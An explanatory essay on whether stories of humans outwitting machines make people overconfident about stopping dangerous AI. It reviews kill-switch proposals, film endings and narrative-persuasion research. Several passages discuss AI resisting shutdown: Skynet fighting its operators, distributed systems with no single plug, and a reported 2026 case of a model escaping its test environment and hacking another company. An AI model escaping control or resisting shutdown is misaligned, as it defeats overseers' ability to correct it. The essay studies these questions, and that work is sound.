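# Do stories of humans outwitting machines bias judgments about controlling advanced AI?

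## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Stories about machines that turn on their makers are older than the electronic computer. In many of them, the humans win late and against the odds. These are underdog-victory stories, in which weaker humans defeat a stronger machine through wit, courage or a hidden weakness in the machine. Some writers on AI risk suspect that fiction distorts judgment about real machines. In one version of this claim, people who have watched many such victories become too sure that somebody could stop a dangerous AI at the last moment by throwing a switch. No known experiment tests the whole claim, so anyone judging it has to rely on arguments about fiction, research on persuasion and surveys of what people believe.

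Bill Nye, an American science educator and television presenter, voiced the belief in a video interview for Big Think. He had enjoyed *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about a humanoid robot, and was reminded of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which computers take charge of the world's nuclear arsenals. He said that if people can build a computer smart enough to decide to kill them, "we can unplug it". In August 2016, IEET's *Worrying about the Robo-pocalypse Is a First-World Problem* repeated the remark as mockery of people who worry.

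Nye can hardly have learned his confidence from the endings of the two films he had in mind. *Ex Machina* ends with the robot free and its maker dead. In *Colossus*, nobody can cut the machine's power because its builders have sealed it in a mountain with its own reactor. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* (2019), a review of the film's technology, found the story quite believable, with the major exception that engineers would make such a machine impossible to unplug. Nye gave practical reasons for his confidence: humans control the electricity, and automated trains and sewer valves stop when someone cuts the power. The interview therefore shows that he thought of films when he considered dangerous AI, but not that films gave him the belief.

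An ordinary viewer reacted to *Colossus* in much the same way in *AI Escaping Human Control*, a thread on a forum for Mac users, concluding that until an AI can build its own fortress, "we always have access to the shut-off switch". Another member, who had taught the film in a course, remembered that its bleak ending devastated the students. Other people express the same confidence without mentioning a film. A column in Scientific American quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, asking whether humans wouldn't notice a machine takeover and start "turning these computers off". By December 2024, Schmidt still spoke of unplugging AI, but he added that humans must make sure it cannot counteract the attempt (Fortune, 2024). In September 2026, President Trump said of rogue AI that we "always have something to stop them". *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*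 (Scribner, 2026) quotes his remark alongside the observation that strong AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug.

### Last resorts and calibration

Nye's plug is an example of a last-resort countermeasure, a step people take after an AI is already acting against human wishes, such as cutting its power or disabling networks. Safer training, testing before release and limits on what a system can access come earlier. A person may trust these earlier measures a lot or very little without having any view about the plug.

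*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists six escalating responses to an out-of-control AI: detection and monitoring, revoking the system's credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, compelling network firms to disconnect the data centre, and cutting the facility off from the electrical grid. The power cut comes last because it is the least precise and costliest step, and it is the only one the paper calls "last-resort". The claim about stories needs a wider meaning of that term, because film heroes smash, infect and outwit machines as often as they unplug them.

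In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The announcement from Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a requirement of this kind. That support doesn't show that voters trust a kill switch to work, since a voter may well support the requirement because she doubts that anyone could stop such a system today.

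People are overconfident when they are right less often than their stated confidence implies. A forecaster who says "80%" on a hundred occasions is well calibrated if the event happens about eighty times, and overconfident if it happens fifty times. Nobody has a record of a hundred attempts to stop an AI more capable than its makers, so judging whether people are too confident that they could stop one requires indirect evidence. It also requires specifying which AI they would be trying to stop. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut might help against a moderately dangerous AI on identifiable hardware, but probably would not work against one that can re-establish itself on other machines faster than officials can issue an order. Ninety per cent confidence could be reasonable in the first case and badly wrong in the second.

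### Two arguments about fiction

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published the best-known statement of the general worry about learning from novels and films. He used the term "generalization from fictional evidence" for the mistake of treating invented events as observations of the world. He reported that when he introduced the subject of advanced AI, people responded more than half the time by naming *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

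Part of Yudkowsky's complaint is that storytellers and forecasters have different jobs. A forecaster can give one outcome 60% and another 40%, or admit that she doesn't know, but a novelist has to pick one course of events and fill it with detail. He parodied fiction written like a forecast with a space adventurer whose sword is titanium with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. He thought correcting for the genre's known distortions was not enough, because even a conscientious author describes one course of events instead of assigning probabilities to several.

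He also thought that a film does its damage before any argument starts, by determining which possibility people discuss. He explained this with information theory, in which each bit of evidence doubles the odds on a hypothesis. A scenario so specific that it starts at odds of about one to 2<sup>100</sup> needs 98 bits of evidence to reach odds of one to four, where it starts to merit discussion, and only five more to reach eight to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to single out the scenario from the alternatives. Someone who opens by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has singled out a scenario without gathering that evidence.

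People can know that a story is fiction and still let it influence their judgment. Yudkowsky granted that viewers know the films are false. Fans of *The Terminator* did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war. But he noticed that in conversation they cited that war as a case to learn from, as they might cite the fall of an Italian city-state. Viewers remember events they know are fictional, and people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

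Yudkowsky offers little evidence that fiction biases judgments about AI. He recalls conversations and briefly mentions laboratory work on how glimpsing a word can affect later estimates. He also doesn't specify the direction of the bias. His leading example is a person who objects to building a very smart AI because it led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, a case in which the film made someone more afraid of AI.

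The direction of the claimed bias comes from an earlier paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that if television, films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should suspect ourselves of good-story bias. This means overrating outcomes that make good stories, because they feel familiar, and underrating those that make dull ones. For example, hardly any films show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning, yet Bostrom thought this may be much more probable than heroes repelling an invasion of "monsters or robot warriors", which is more fun to watch. He suggested giving the dramatic scenarios somewhat less credence and the boring ones more, which might also raise one's estimate of extinction risk as a whole.

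Bostrom offered this as a supposition. He called risk perception a "rather messy field" and its data on bias ambiguous. He cited surveys in which about three quarters of motorists thought themselves safer than the typical driver, and almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field. But he also cited a study whose findings were consistent with the public estimating risks rationally. He added that even firm proof of bias about personal risks should be extended to the fate of the species only with care. In his own example, the robot invasion is itself a dramatic event, so good-story bias should lead people to overrate the chance of the attack as well as the rescue.

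### Fear of the machine and faith in the rescue

The attack and the rescue in these stories correspond to two separate beliefs. Perceived threat is how likely and how serious a person thinks harm from AI is. Perceived efficacy is how likely a person thinks human action is to stop that harm. The claim about underdog victories concerns efficacy, and holds that these stories make people too confident that humans would prevail. The more familiar complaint about science fiction concerns threat, and holds that films have made people too afraid.

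The cryptographer Matthew Green made that complaint when he divided the AI safety community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and people who "saw Terminator too many times". The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, replied that history contains very few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, so experts and citizens alike turn to fictional ones. The best real comparison he had seen was with "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists give microbes new abilities. Drezner's reply explains why people talk about Skynet, the rogue defence network of the *Terminator* films, but neither he nor Green offered data on whether such talk leaves people more afraid than they should be.

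The pseudonymous essayist skluug argues that the *Terminator* films get the threat about right. skluug reduces the worry about AI to two claims, that people may build machines more powerful than themselves and that those machines may not share human goals, and finds both in *The Terminator*. skluug also points out that Skynet doesn't hate anyone, in reply to critics who often object that the real concern has nothing to do with robots that hate people. In the first film, Skynet classes all humans as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back to survive. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that an AI with almost any goal has reason to remove whatever could keep it from that goal. On this view, advocates who disown the comparison do so mainly to avoid sounding silly, and they give up a picture that the public already understands.

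Events have since supported this defence. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) called "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for the date and wrote that the film now looked more like a forecast. But even if the film forecast the break-out well, it may still be wrong about the human comeback. skluug concedes that the war in *The Terminator* is a "broadly fair fight", that the machines never do anything especially clever, and that there would be no film if humans stood no chance. If real systems turn out to be far more capable than people, the accurate comparison would be "worse than Terminator".

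One film could therefore make people think both that an AI attack is more likely and that humans are more likely to stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before seeing *The Terminator* a woman puts the chance that an AI will turn on humanity at 10%, and the chance that people would then stop it at 50%, which leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe. After watching a waitress crush the killer machine in a hydraulic press, she raises those figures to 20% and 80%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4%. A pollster who asked only whether she feared AI would miss her greater confidence that people would stop it. In the sequel, an attempt to shut the AI down fails and helps start the war, so viewers might lose faith in off switches while gaining faith in human resistance.

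Faith in a rescue also doesn't have to make people complacent. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films in which astronauts save the world from an object on course to hit the Earth. Ord says the films drew wide attention just as asteroid preparedness was winning lasting political support. A real comet had also struck Jupiter a few years before, so the films don't account for all of that support, and Ord was not optimistic that the success could be repeated for other risks. Still, the example suggests that people who believe a danger can be beaten may be more willing to pay to beat it, a possibility that the claim about overconfidence leaves out.

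### Four steps that can each fail

The claim that underdog-victory stories make people too confident is a chain of four separate statements.

1. Stories about dangerous machines usually end in human victory. *Colossus* and *Ex Machina* do not, and only a count of many endings can show which kind is typical.
2. Stories change what people believe about the real world. Viewers might instead enjoy a film and leave their beliefs where they were.
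3. These stories change one belief in particular, that last-resort countermeasures would work. An audience could come away with more fear, or with a higher opinion of human courage, and no new view about switches. The experiments nearest to the question have mostly measured fear.
4. The resulting confidence is higher than the evidence warrants. If people start out too gloomy about their chances, a story that cheers them up improves their calibration.

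Evidence for one step does little to support the others. Nye may be overconfident for reasons unrelated to films, in which case the fourth step would hold for him but the third would not. The whole claim is also less likely than any single step. A reader who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 24%. The claim that fiction inflates fear needs a similar series of steps, starting from frequent machine attacks rather than human victories and ending in too much alarm rather than too much confidence. Both claims could be true of the same audience, because one is about how well people think they can control AI (efficacy) and the other is about how dangerous they think it is (threat).

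## Who wins in stories about dangerous machines, and why?

Humans usually win, at least in films, according to the one known count of endings. Jason Boyd's *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* sorts 157 films about artificial intelligence by how the danger turns out. In 81 of them, the AI becomes dangerous and humans avert the threat. In 56, which Boyd labels "no doom", the AI causes no catastrophe for humanity, as in *Her* or *WALL-E*. In the other 20, which he labels "full doom", the machine wins permanently, leaving humanity extinct, enslaved or under its control. The claim about underdog victories concerns only stories with a dangerous machine, so it excludes the 56 "no doom" films. Humans prevail in 81 of the remaining 101, or about 80%.

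Boyd is a science fiction writer, and his count is informal. He doesn't report having a second coder check his labels, and some of his numbers are inconsistent. His table lists 157 films, but he mentions 61 in one passage, and he puts full doom at about one film in nine when the table gives one in eight. He also defines a category for films that end with the threat still active, yet the table has no row for it. If 20 of the 81 averted threats belonged in that missing row or among the defeats, humans would still prevail in 61 of 101 films, or 60%. The claim that humans usually win therefore holds even if a fair number of films were miscoded, but the 80% figure is rough.

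Some of the labels are debatable, even with careful coding. Boyd says the threat in *The Terminator* is averted "sort of", because the heroine destroys the machine that hunts her but the nuclear war still lies ahead. He puts *9* and *Oblivion* under full doom because machines have already devastated humanity when those stories begin. Yet the heroes of both films destroy the enemy machine by the end, so an audience could easily remember them as victories. The category of averted threats also includes threats of very different scale, so a killer doll in one family's house counts as much as a computer with nuclear missiles.

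### What scholars have counted instead

Academic studies of machines in fiction have mostly categorized what the machine is like and how it treats people, so they are more relevant to the rival claim that fiction makes people too afraid.

Counts differ on how often fictional machines are dangerous. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* applied a trained model to more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries. AI characters appeared in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade and were villains about half the time, a share that has held steady for seventy years. Oliveira and Yadollahi analysed 34 popular films and franchises with social robots and found the robots either very sociable or violent, with the sociable ones slightly more common. Boyd found a higher proportion of dangerous machines, 101 of 157, perhaps because he looked for films that bear on AI catastrophe.

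In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to group passages from the synopses of 113 films by shared vocabulary. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", held 27% of the classified text and included words such as "shoot", "gun" and "run". The next largest, at 22%, came mainly from *Star Wars* and showed AI fighting on the human side. These percentages are shares of text, not of films, so longer synopses count for more.

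The bleakest figure comes from *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), which found that fictional machines chose acceptably only 21.2% of the time. A language model recalled moments in 824 films, series, novels and science books when an AI or robot made an important decision, and people then marked which actions they would want the machine to take. The percentage is based on only 51 labelled questions, and the language model worked from memory. It got Skynet's motive wrong, for instance, describing the nuclear strike as a logical way to preserve the planet rather than as self-defence. Even a correct figure would not measure who wins, because a machine that decides badly can still lose at the end of the story.

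The gap is larger for novels, because nobody seems to have studied books the way Boyd studied films. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) covers 115 fictional AIs, 93 of them from novels, assembled with the help of Japanese science fiction critics. It scores each for friendliness, consciousness, learning and similar traits, but not for who wins. *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 134 films, comes a little closer to plot. It separates robots that remain servants to the end from those that leave their duties, and puts the second group at 15%, but a robot can leave its duties without defeating humanity.

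### How the humans win

Film heroes beat machines in a handful of ways, and each works only because the writer has given the machine a particular weakness.

The plainest way humans win in these stories is with an off switch. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship's computer, HAL, kills all but one of the crew. The survivor, Dave Bowman, climbs into the room that houses its mind and pulls out the memory modules one by one while HAL pleads with him. HAL controls the doors, the air supply and the flow of information, which should make it nearly impossible to fight. But it has no copy that can take over the ship, and no means of hurting a man who has reached that room. In *T.I.M.*, according to Verdict, the heroine halts a murderous robot with a safe phrase. The writers had to suppose that a robot out of everyone's control would still obey one particular sentence.

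In other films the hero defeats the machine with a paradox or a riddle. The secret agent in Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965) gives the city's ruling computer a riddle it cannot handle, and the computer breaks down. This works only if the machine cannot leave a question unanswered and one bad question is enough to stop everything else it does. When asked about the sentence "this sentence is false", present-day chatbots write a few paragraphs on it and carry on. John Carpenter made fun of the device in *Dark Star* (1974), in which an astronaut argues philosophy with a talking bomb to stop it exploding, but the bomb decides that it is God and explodes.

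A third kind of hero finds the single weak point. In *I, Robot* (2004), the central computer, VIKI, commands an army of household robots, which stop fighting as soon as the hero kills it by injecting its brain with microscopic machines. This works only if all control passes through one brain and a policeman can reach it. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) notes that VIKI has the same goal as the computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, which imprisons humanity to end conflict. The two stories end in opposite ways largely because the writers put VIKI's brain in a company's headquarters and sealed Colossus inside a mountain.

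Sacrifice plays the same part in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). An engineer dies blowing up the laboratory where his research would have led to Skynet, and the friendly Terminator has itself lowered into molten steel because the last chip is in its head. The audience has to accept that the invention depends on those few objects and that no other laboratory will make it. *Terminator 3* (2003) drops that assumption. As Boyd points out, the heroes of the second film had only delayed the war, and by the third film Skynet is too widely distributed to stop.

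Finally, the machine may abandon its plan. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer prepares to launch missiles because it cannot tell a simulated nuclear war from a real one. The young hero gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner, and it calls off the attack. This works on a machine that is trying to win and learns that it can't, but it would be useless against one whose plan succeeds whether or not people survive.

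*WarGames* fits poorly with the claim about off switches. When a general demands that the computer be unplugged, an adviser explains that the missile silos would treat the silence as a sign that headquarters had been destroyed, and would launch. The film might leave viewers with more faith in clever teenagers but less in unplugging a machine. Boyd writes that in the typical AI film "somebody finds the off switch", but he means it loosely. His list of methods includes blowing up the facility, uploading a virus, removing a chip and crashing a ship, and he doesn't say how often each occurs. His count of 81 human victories therefore can't show how often films present the kind of last-resort countermeasure that officials might really use.

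### Why writers choose these endings

A contest holds an audience only while either side might win, so writers adjust the machine's powers until it is strong enough to frighten people and weak enough to lose. Boyd adds that total doom is a commercial problem because it is hard to resolve, hard to follow with a sequel and likely to leave audiences unhappy. Audiences also tend to like underdogs, which gives writers another reason to let the humans win.

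Sudden and complete defeat is the hardest outcome to film. If an AI quietly prepared a disease, released it everywhere at once and killed everyone within hours, nobody would discover the plan, argue about it or resist, so the film would have nothing between its opening and its end. Bostrom expected people to underrate this sort of dull catastrophe.

*Smarter than us* (Armstrong, 2014), a short book on advanced AI, opens by contrasting a killer robot, which relies on force, with a machine whose power lies in planning. In the opening pages, which IEET reprinted, Skynet sends a Terminator to destroy another AI, a simple program on a laptop in a university IT department. The Terminator machine-guns the department until only the laptop is left to shoot. Armstrong argues that humans steer the future because they are the smartest animals, not the strongest or fastest, and that they would hand control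 to any machine that was smarter still. A human hero has a chance in a gunfight that they would not have in a contest of planning against a far better planner.

This helps to explain why film-makers keep giving their machines bodies and fixed locations. Boyd observes that heroes can shoot, crush, trick or unplug a single robot, whereas a system built into military command, policing and finance has "no single neck to snap". Writers who begin with such a system often add a single point of weakness later. The Entity, the AI in the latest *Mission: Impossible* films, has spread through the world's information networks, and the heroes beat it by luring it into one storage device that a thief can pull out by hand.

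All these pressures would operate whether or not real machines could be stopped. Suppose 80% of films about dangerous AI would end in rescue whether such an AI were easy or impossible to stop. Counting the endings would then give no evidence about which is true. The percentages in the two cases may not be exactly equal, since film-makers borrow from real technology, but the needs of a plot probably account for far more of the endings than anything engineers know.

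### When the machine wins

Humans lose in some of the best-known films in the genre. *Colossus* is the most direct counterexample to the underdog-victory story, because its characters try the usual tricks. They plot in secret, try to overload the computer and start disarming its missiles, but Colossus sees through all of it. The film ends with the machine promising humanity peace in return for obedience. The defeat happens slowly, one failed countermeasure after another, which sustains the drama.

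*Ex Machina* solves this differently, by keeping the humans' defeat small. Ava, the robot, escapes because one lonely man underestimates her and she understands him better than he understands her. Nobody stops her, but she doesn't conquer anything, so the film doesn't fit well into any of the three groups in Boyd's table. It belongs in a group the table lacks, for threats still active at the end. If Boyd filed other films of this kind under "no doom", they were left out of the 101, and the 80% figure for human wins is too high.

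Peiro and colleagues read *The Matrix* (1999) as a world in which humans have already lost the battle and serve the machines as batteries, and Boyd likewise counts it as full doom. Yet the film ends with its hero able to destroy the machines' agents and promising to free everyone else. Different viewers could draw opposite lessons from this underdog victory within a story of human defeat.

Machines also win in plays and prose fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", robots bring about the end of mankind. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to protect people end up taking away their freedom. Without a count of how printed stories end, nobody can tell whether these works are typical, or whether keen science fiction readers see humans lose more often than filmgoers do.

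Audiences also remember some films more than others. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts discussing which stories shape the public's idea of AI mentioned *The Terminator* most often and HAL next, with *Ex Machina* further down. In the two most-mentioned stories, one person is left alone with the machine and destroys or disables it.

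## How do stories change what people believe about the world?

The claim about underdog victories also requires that stories change what people believe about the real world, even when they know the events are invented, and a count of endings can't show that. Psychologists call this effect narrative persuasion and have studied it for more than thirty years, almost always with stories about subjects other than AI. On average, the beliefs of people in these experiments shifted a little toward the story's view.

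### Being carried into a story

The leading explanation is narrative transportation, which means absorption in a story through attention, feeling and mental imagery. In 1993 the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses touch with some of what she knew there and comes back slightly changed. Green and Brock turned this metaphor into a theory in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000) and wrote a questionnaire to measure transportation.

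In their account, the reader becomes so focused on the story that she may not notice someone entering the room. Picturing the scenes makes them feel more like her own experience, and people form strong attitudes from direct experience. She also grows attached to the characters, so their beliefs and experiences influence her more. She finds it harder to recall facts that contradict the story, and has little desire to stop and check. She therefore does less counter-arguing, the silent objecting people usually do when someone tries to persuade them.

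Green and Brock took part of this idea from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who suggested that people believe what they read by default and that disbelieving takes extra effort. A reader absorbed in a story doesn't make that effort. Someone listening to a lecture on emergency shutdowns may look for flaws in the argument, but a film in which the hero pulls out a computer's memory doesn't present an argument to examine.

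Later research has qualified the idea that absorbed readers lose touch with reality. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the field, describes studies in which viewers' attention rose and fell during a film, peaking at suspenseful moments. More absorbed viewers also thought more about themselves and the real world. The evidence better supports the idea that stories weaken people's objections. The review cites a 2020 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies and found that people resisted stories less than other kinds of message, even when the intention to persuade was obvious.

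Absorption may not fully explain why stories persuade people. *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand* (2021) describes a preregistered experiment with 554 participants, who found narratives easier to process than non-narrative texts. People tend to judge a claim more favourably when it is easy to understand. A film might make shutting down a machine seem plausible simply because the scene is easy to follow.

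Green and Brock's questionnaire has fifteen statements, each rated from 1 to 7, so scores run from 15 to 105. Eleven statements suit any story, such as those about whether the reader wanted to learn how it ended and whether her mind wandered, which counts against absorption. The other four are about how vividly she pictured particular characters or objects. To check that scores depend on the story, Green and Brock rewrote a tale about the murder of a little girl so that she instead giggled at a clown blowing bubbles. The average score fell from 74 to 62. But readers fill in the questionnaire afterwards, so they have to recall a state in which they were supposedly paying little attention to themselves.

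### Four experiments

Green and Brock used the story "Murder at the Mall" in three of their four experiments. Adapted from Sherwin Nuland's book about how people die, it describes a psychiatric patient stabbing a girl to death. The story contains no argument about crime or psychiatry, but a reader could infer from it that shopping centres are dangerous, that psychiatric patients need supervision and that the world is unjust.

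In the first experiment, 97 students read the story, some believing it came from a fiction magazine and others from a newspaper. Green and Brock then split them at the middle score for transportation, or absorption in the story. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common, scoring 11.4 against the other half's 10.3 on an index combining two eight-option questions. They also favored restricting psychiatric patients more strongly, though that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

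In the second experiment, with 69 students, Green and Brock tried to change how absorbed people became in the story. They told some students to immerse themselves like an actor preparing a role, others simply to pay attention, and a third group to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader, aged nine or ten. These instructions barely changed absorption and had no detectable effect on beliefs. Several students in the third group said they had tried to follow the instructions but got caught up in the story.

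Afterwards, the students went back through the text and circled its "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled about four passages each, and the less absorbed half circled more than ten. Green and Brock took this as a sign that absorbed readers doubt less, but the result would look the same if noticing mistakes kept readers from becoming absorbed.

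The third experiment repeated the exercise with 274 students and added a third label, presenting the story as a doctor's dream. Again, telling readers to immerse themselves made no difference to how absorbed they were. The more absorbed half again thought violence more common and the world less just than the less absorbed half did, but the two halves no longer differed reliably in their views on psychiatric patients.

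The links between absorption and belief in these three experiments are correlational. Absorption was not randomly assigned, and students who already thought shopping centres dangerous may have found the murder story more gripping. Green and Brock tested this possibility with another 50 students, whose beliefs they had measured five to nine weeks before the reading. The earlier beliefs did not predict absorption, which is some evidence against this explanation, but 50 people are too few to rule out a modest link.

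Green and Brock chose a gentler story for their fourth experiment, which had 258 students. In "Two Were Left", a starving boy and his dog are stranded on an ice floe, and neither can bring himself to attack the other. A pilot rescues them after seeing sunlight glint on the knife the boy has thrown away. Some students read the story normally and others hunted for difficult words in it, while one control group read an unrelated story and another read nothing. This time the word hunt lowered the average transportation score as intended, from 64 to 59.

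Average scores on a seven-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship also differed: 4.50 for the control groups, 4.65 for the word-hunters and 4.86 for the normal readers. This is the only one of the four experiments in which a change in absorption caused by the experimenters went with a change in belief. The two groups of readers differed by about a fifth of a point, or about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary).

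The word-hunters also remembered the story slightly less well, and once Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant. But they also reported that memory scores were unrelated to beliefs, and that the difference remained when they measured comprehension in another way. Even if absorption caused the difference, the beliefs were ideals, such as whether a person should die for a best friend, and Green and Brock did not ask these readers how likely anything was.

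Labeling the story as fact or fiction made no overall difference to readers' beliefs in any of the four experiments. The early experiments tested this poorly, because 32 of the 97 students in the first got the label wrong or didn't know it. In the fourth, students had to confirm the label before reading. Nearly all remembered it, and those who thought they were reading fiction changed their beliefs as much as those who thought they were reading history. These results partly support Yudkowsky's suspicion that people draw on *The Terminator* even though they know it is invented, because knowing a story was fiction did not reduce its effect on readers' beliefs.

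### How large the effect is

The best-known meta-analyses of narrative persuasion measure different things, and their figures are easy to confuse. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) combined 132 effects from 76 articles to find what correlates with absorption in a story. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, absorption correlated at .26 with beliefs that matched the story, .44 with attitudes and .31 with intentions. Its correlation with critical thoughts was –.20, meaning that more absorbed people tended to have fewer of them. These figures compare more absorbed people with less absorbed people, so they don't measure the effect of watching a film compared with not watching it. They also leave the same doubt about cause and effect as Green and Brock's first three experiments.

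The figures may also be fragile. Two years earlier, three of the same four researchers had published a shorter analysis, *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion* (van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels, 2012). It put the correlation with attitudes at only .11, and the correlation with "cognitive responses", which included beliefs about the story's topic, at .07. The 2014 paper stated that no other meta-analysis of transportation existed, so it did not compare the two. Different rules for choosing studies may explain part of the gap, since the later analysis accepted only three questionnaires as measures of absorption.

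The effect of encountering a story, compared with not encountering one, is more relevant to the claim about AI films. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found a correlation of .17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it, based on 37 studies with 7,376 people. The correlations were .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions and .23 for behaviour, the last from only five studies. It made no difference whether people read, heard or watched the story. Results were mixed on whether fiction persuades as well as fact. The effect also varied between studies for reasons Braddock and Dillard could not identify.

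Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for, and .17 squared is about .03. Exposure to the story therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in belief. The same result can be written as a gap between two groups, measured in standard deviations and called d:

d = 2r / √(1 – r²) = 0.34 / 0.985 ≈ 0.35

As a hypothetical example, suppose people who have not seen a certain film put the chance that an off switch would stop a dangerous AI at 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With an effect of this size, people who had seen the film would average 57%. The typical viewer would be more confident in the switch than about 64% of non-viewers, compared with 50% if the film had no effect. In a randomly chosen pair of one viewer and one non-viewer, the viewer would be more confident about 60% of the time.

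An effect this small explains little about any one person's beliefs. We should not conclude that someone with great faith in off switches got it from films, because the other 97% of the variation has other sources. Across a population, however, seven points could matter. The average also does not show how the change is distributed. Every viewer might move by seven points, or one in five might move by 35 while the rest do not move.

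Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, compared stories with non-narrative messages such as brochures and lists of reasons. Across 14 studies, stories had a small advantage in changing attitudes (d = 0.17) and intentions (d = 0.16). They found no advantage for beliefs, where the difference was 0.02 immediately after the message (95% CI –0.12 to 0.17) and 0.11 at later follow-ups (95% CI –0.11 to 0.34).

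This is compatible with Braddock and Dillard's result, because they included studies that compared a story with no message. A story and a brochure can both change beliefs by about the same amount. Only five of Oschatz and Marker's 14 studies measured beliefs immediately, so a small advantage for stories remains possible. Twelve of the 14 concerned health. Still, their result counts against the idea that fiction is especially good at changing what people think is true. If films shape beliefs about AI more than technical reports do, the more likely reason is that far more people watch the films.

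Studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, which can inflate a pooled result. Van Laer and colleagues calculated in 2014 that it would take between 80 and 6,627 unseen studies with no effect to make their various correlations statistically insignificant. This is evidence that the correlations are not zero, but they could still be smaller than they appear. Oschatz and Marker found no significant sign of the lopsided pattern that appears when small studies with weak results are missing, but they checked only delayed effects, and such a test can easily miss bias with only 14 studies. The true effect on beliefs could therefore be somewhat smaller than Braddock and Dillard's .17.

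Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) tested identical messages on a national sample of American adults, on state legislators and on people recruited through an online platform, and found that the effects on absorption and counter-arguing varied substantially between the groups. Much of the research on stories' effects relies on students, whose responses may be a poor guide to those of the officials who would have to decide whether to shut down a data centre.

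### Picking up false facts

Whether an off switch stops a machine is a factual matter, so research on factual claims is closer to the question than research on loyalty or justice. Gerrig and Deborah Prentice began this work in 1991 with "The Kidnapping", a story about a student whose friends and parents stage his abduction as a trick. The characters mention claims about the real world, which were true in some versions of the story and false in others. One group of readers might read that most mental illness is not contagious, and another group that it is. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, report that readers who had seen the false version of a claim later took longer to judge whether the claim was true.

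In further experiments, published in 1997 with Daniel Bailis, Prentice and Gerrig found that readers also came to agree more with the unsupported claims, including blatantly false ones. This happened only when the story took place at a university other than the reader's own, perhaps because a familiar setting made readers think harder. Christian Wheeler, Green and Brock then ran three exact replications, reported in *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999). Readers again became more willing to accept the characters' claims, but the setting made no difference.

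Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories containing information about the real world. Readers relied on the stories even when they contradicted fairly well-known facts. A follow-up, *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), found that warning readers about errors did not reduce this reliance. Shortly after reading, people could usually tell which information had come from a story, but they were worse at this a week later.

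Stories may nevertheless be a poor way to teach incidental facts. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* presents arguments on both sides. Absorbed readers have less access to the knowledge that would expose an error, but they are also busy following the plot and may not take in a passing remark. A claim's role in the plot therefore probably matters. Green and Appel describe experiments by Michael Dahlstrom in which readers were more likely to accept a statement if it changed what happened next in the story, a difference that lasted at least two weeks. In a film that ends with a shutdown, whether the shutdown works is central to the plot.

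### Whether the effect fades

Appel and Richter argued that fiction's effect on beliefs grows over time. This matters because most viewers saw *The Terminator* years ago, so an effect that fades within days would be of little importance. They moved "The Kidnapping" to Heidelberg, added a love story and gave it to 58 people, while another 23 read an unrelated story. Each version contained eight true and eight false claims. Half the participants rated their agreement with the claims right after reading, and the other half two weeks later.

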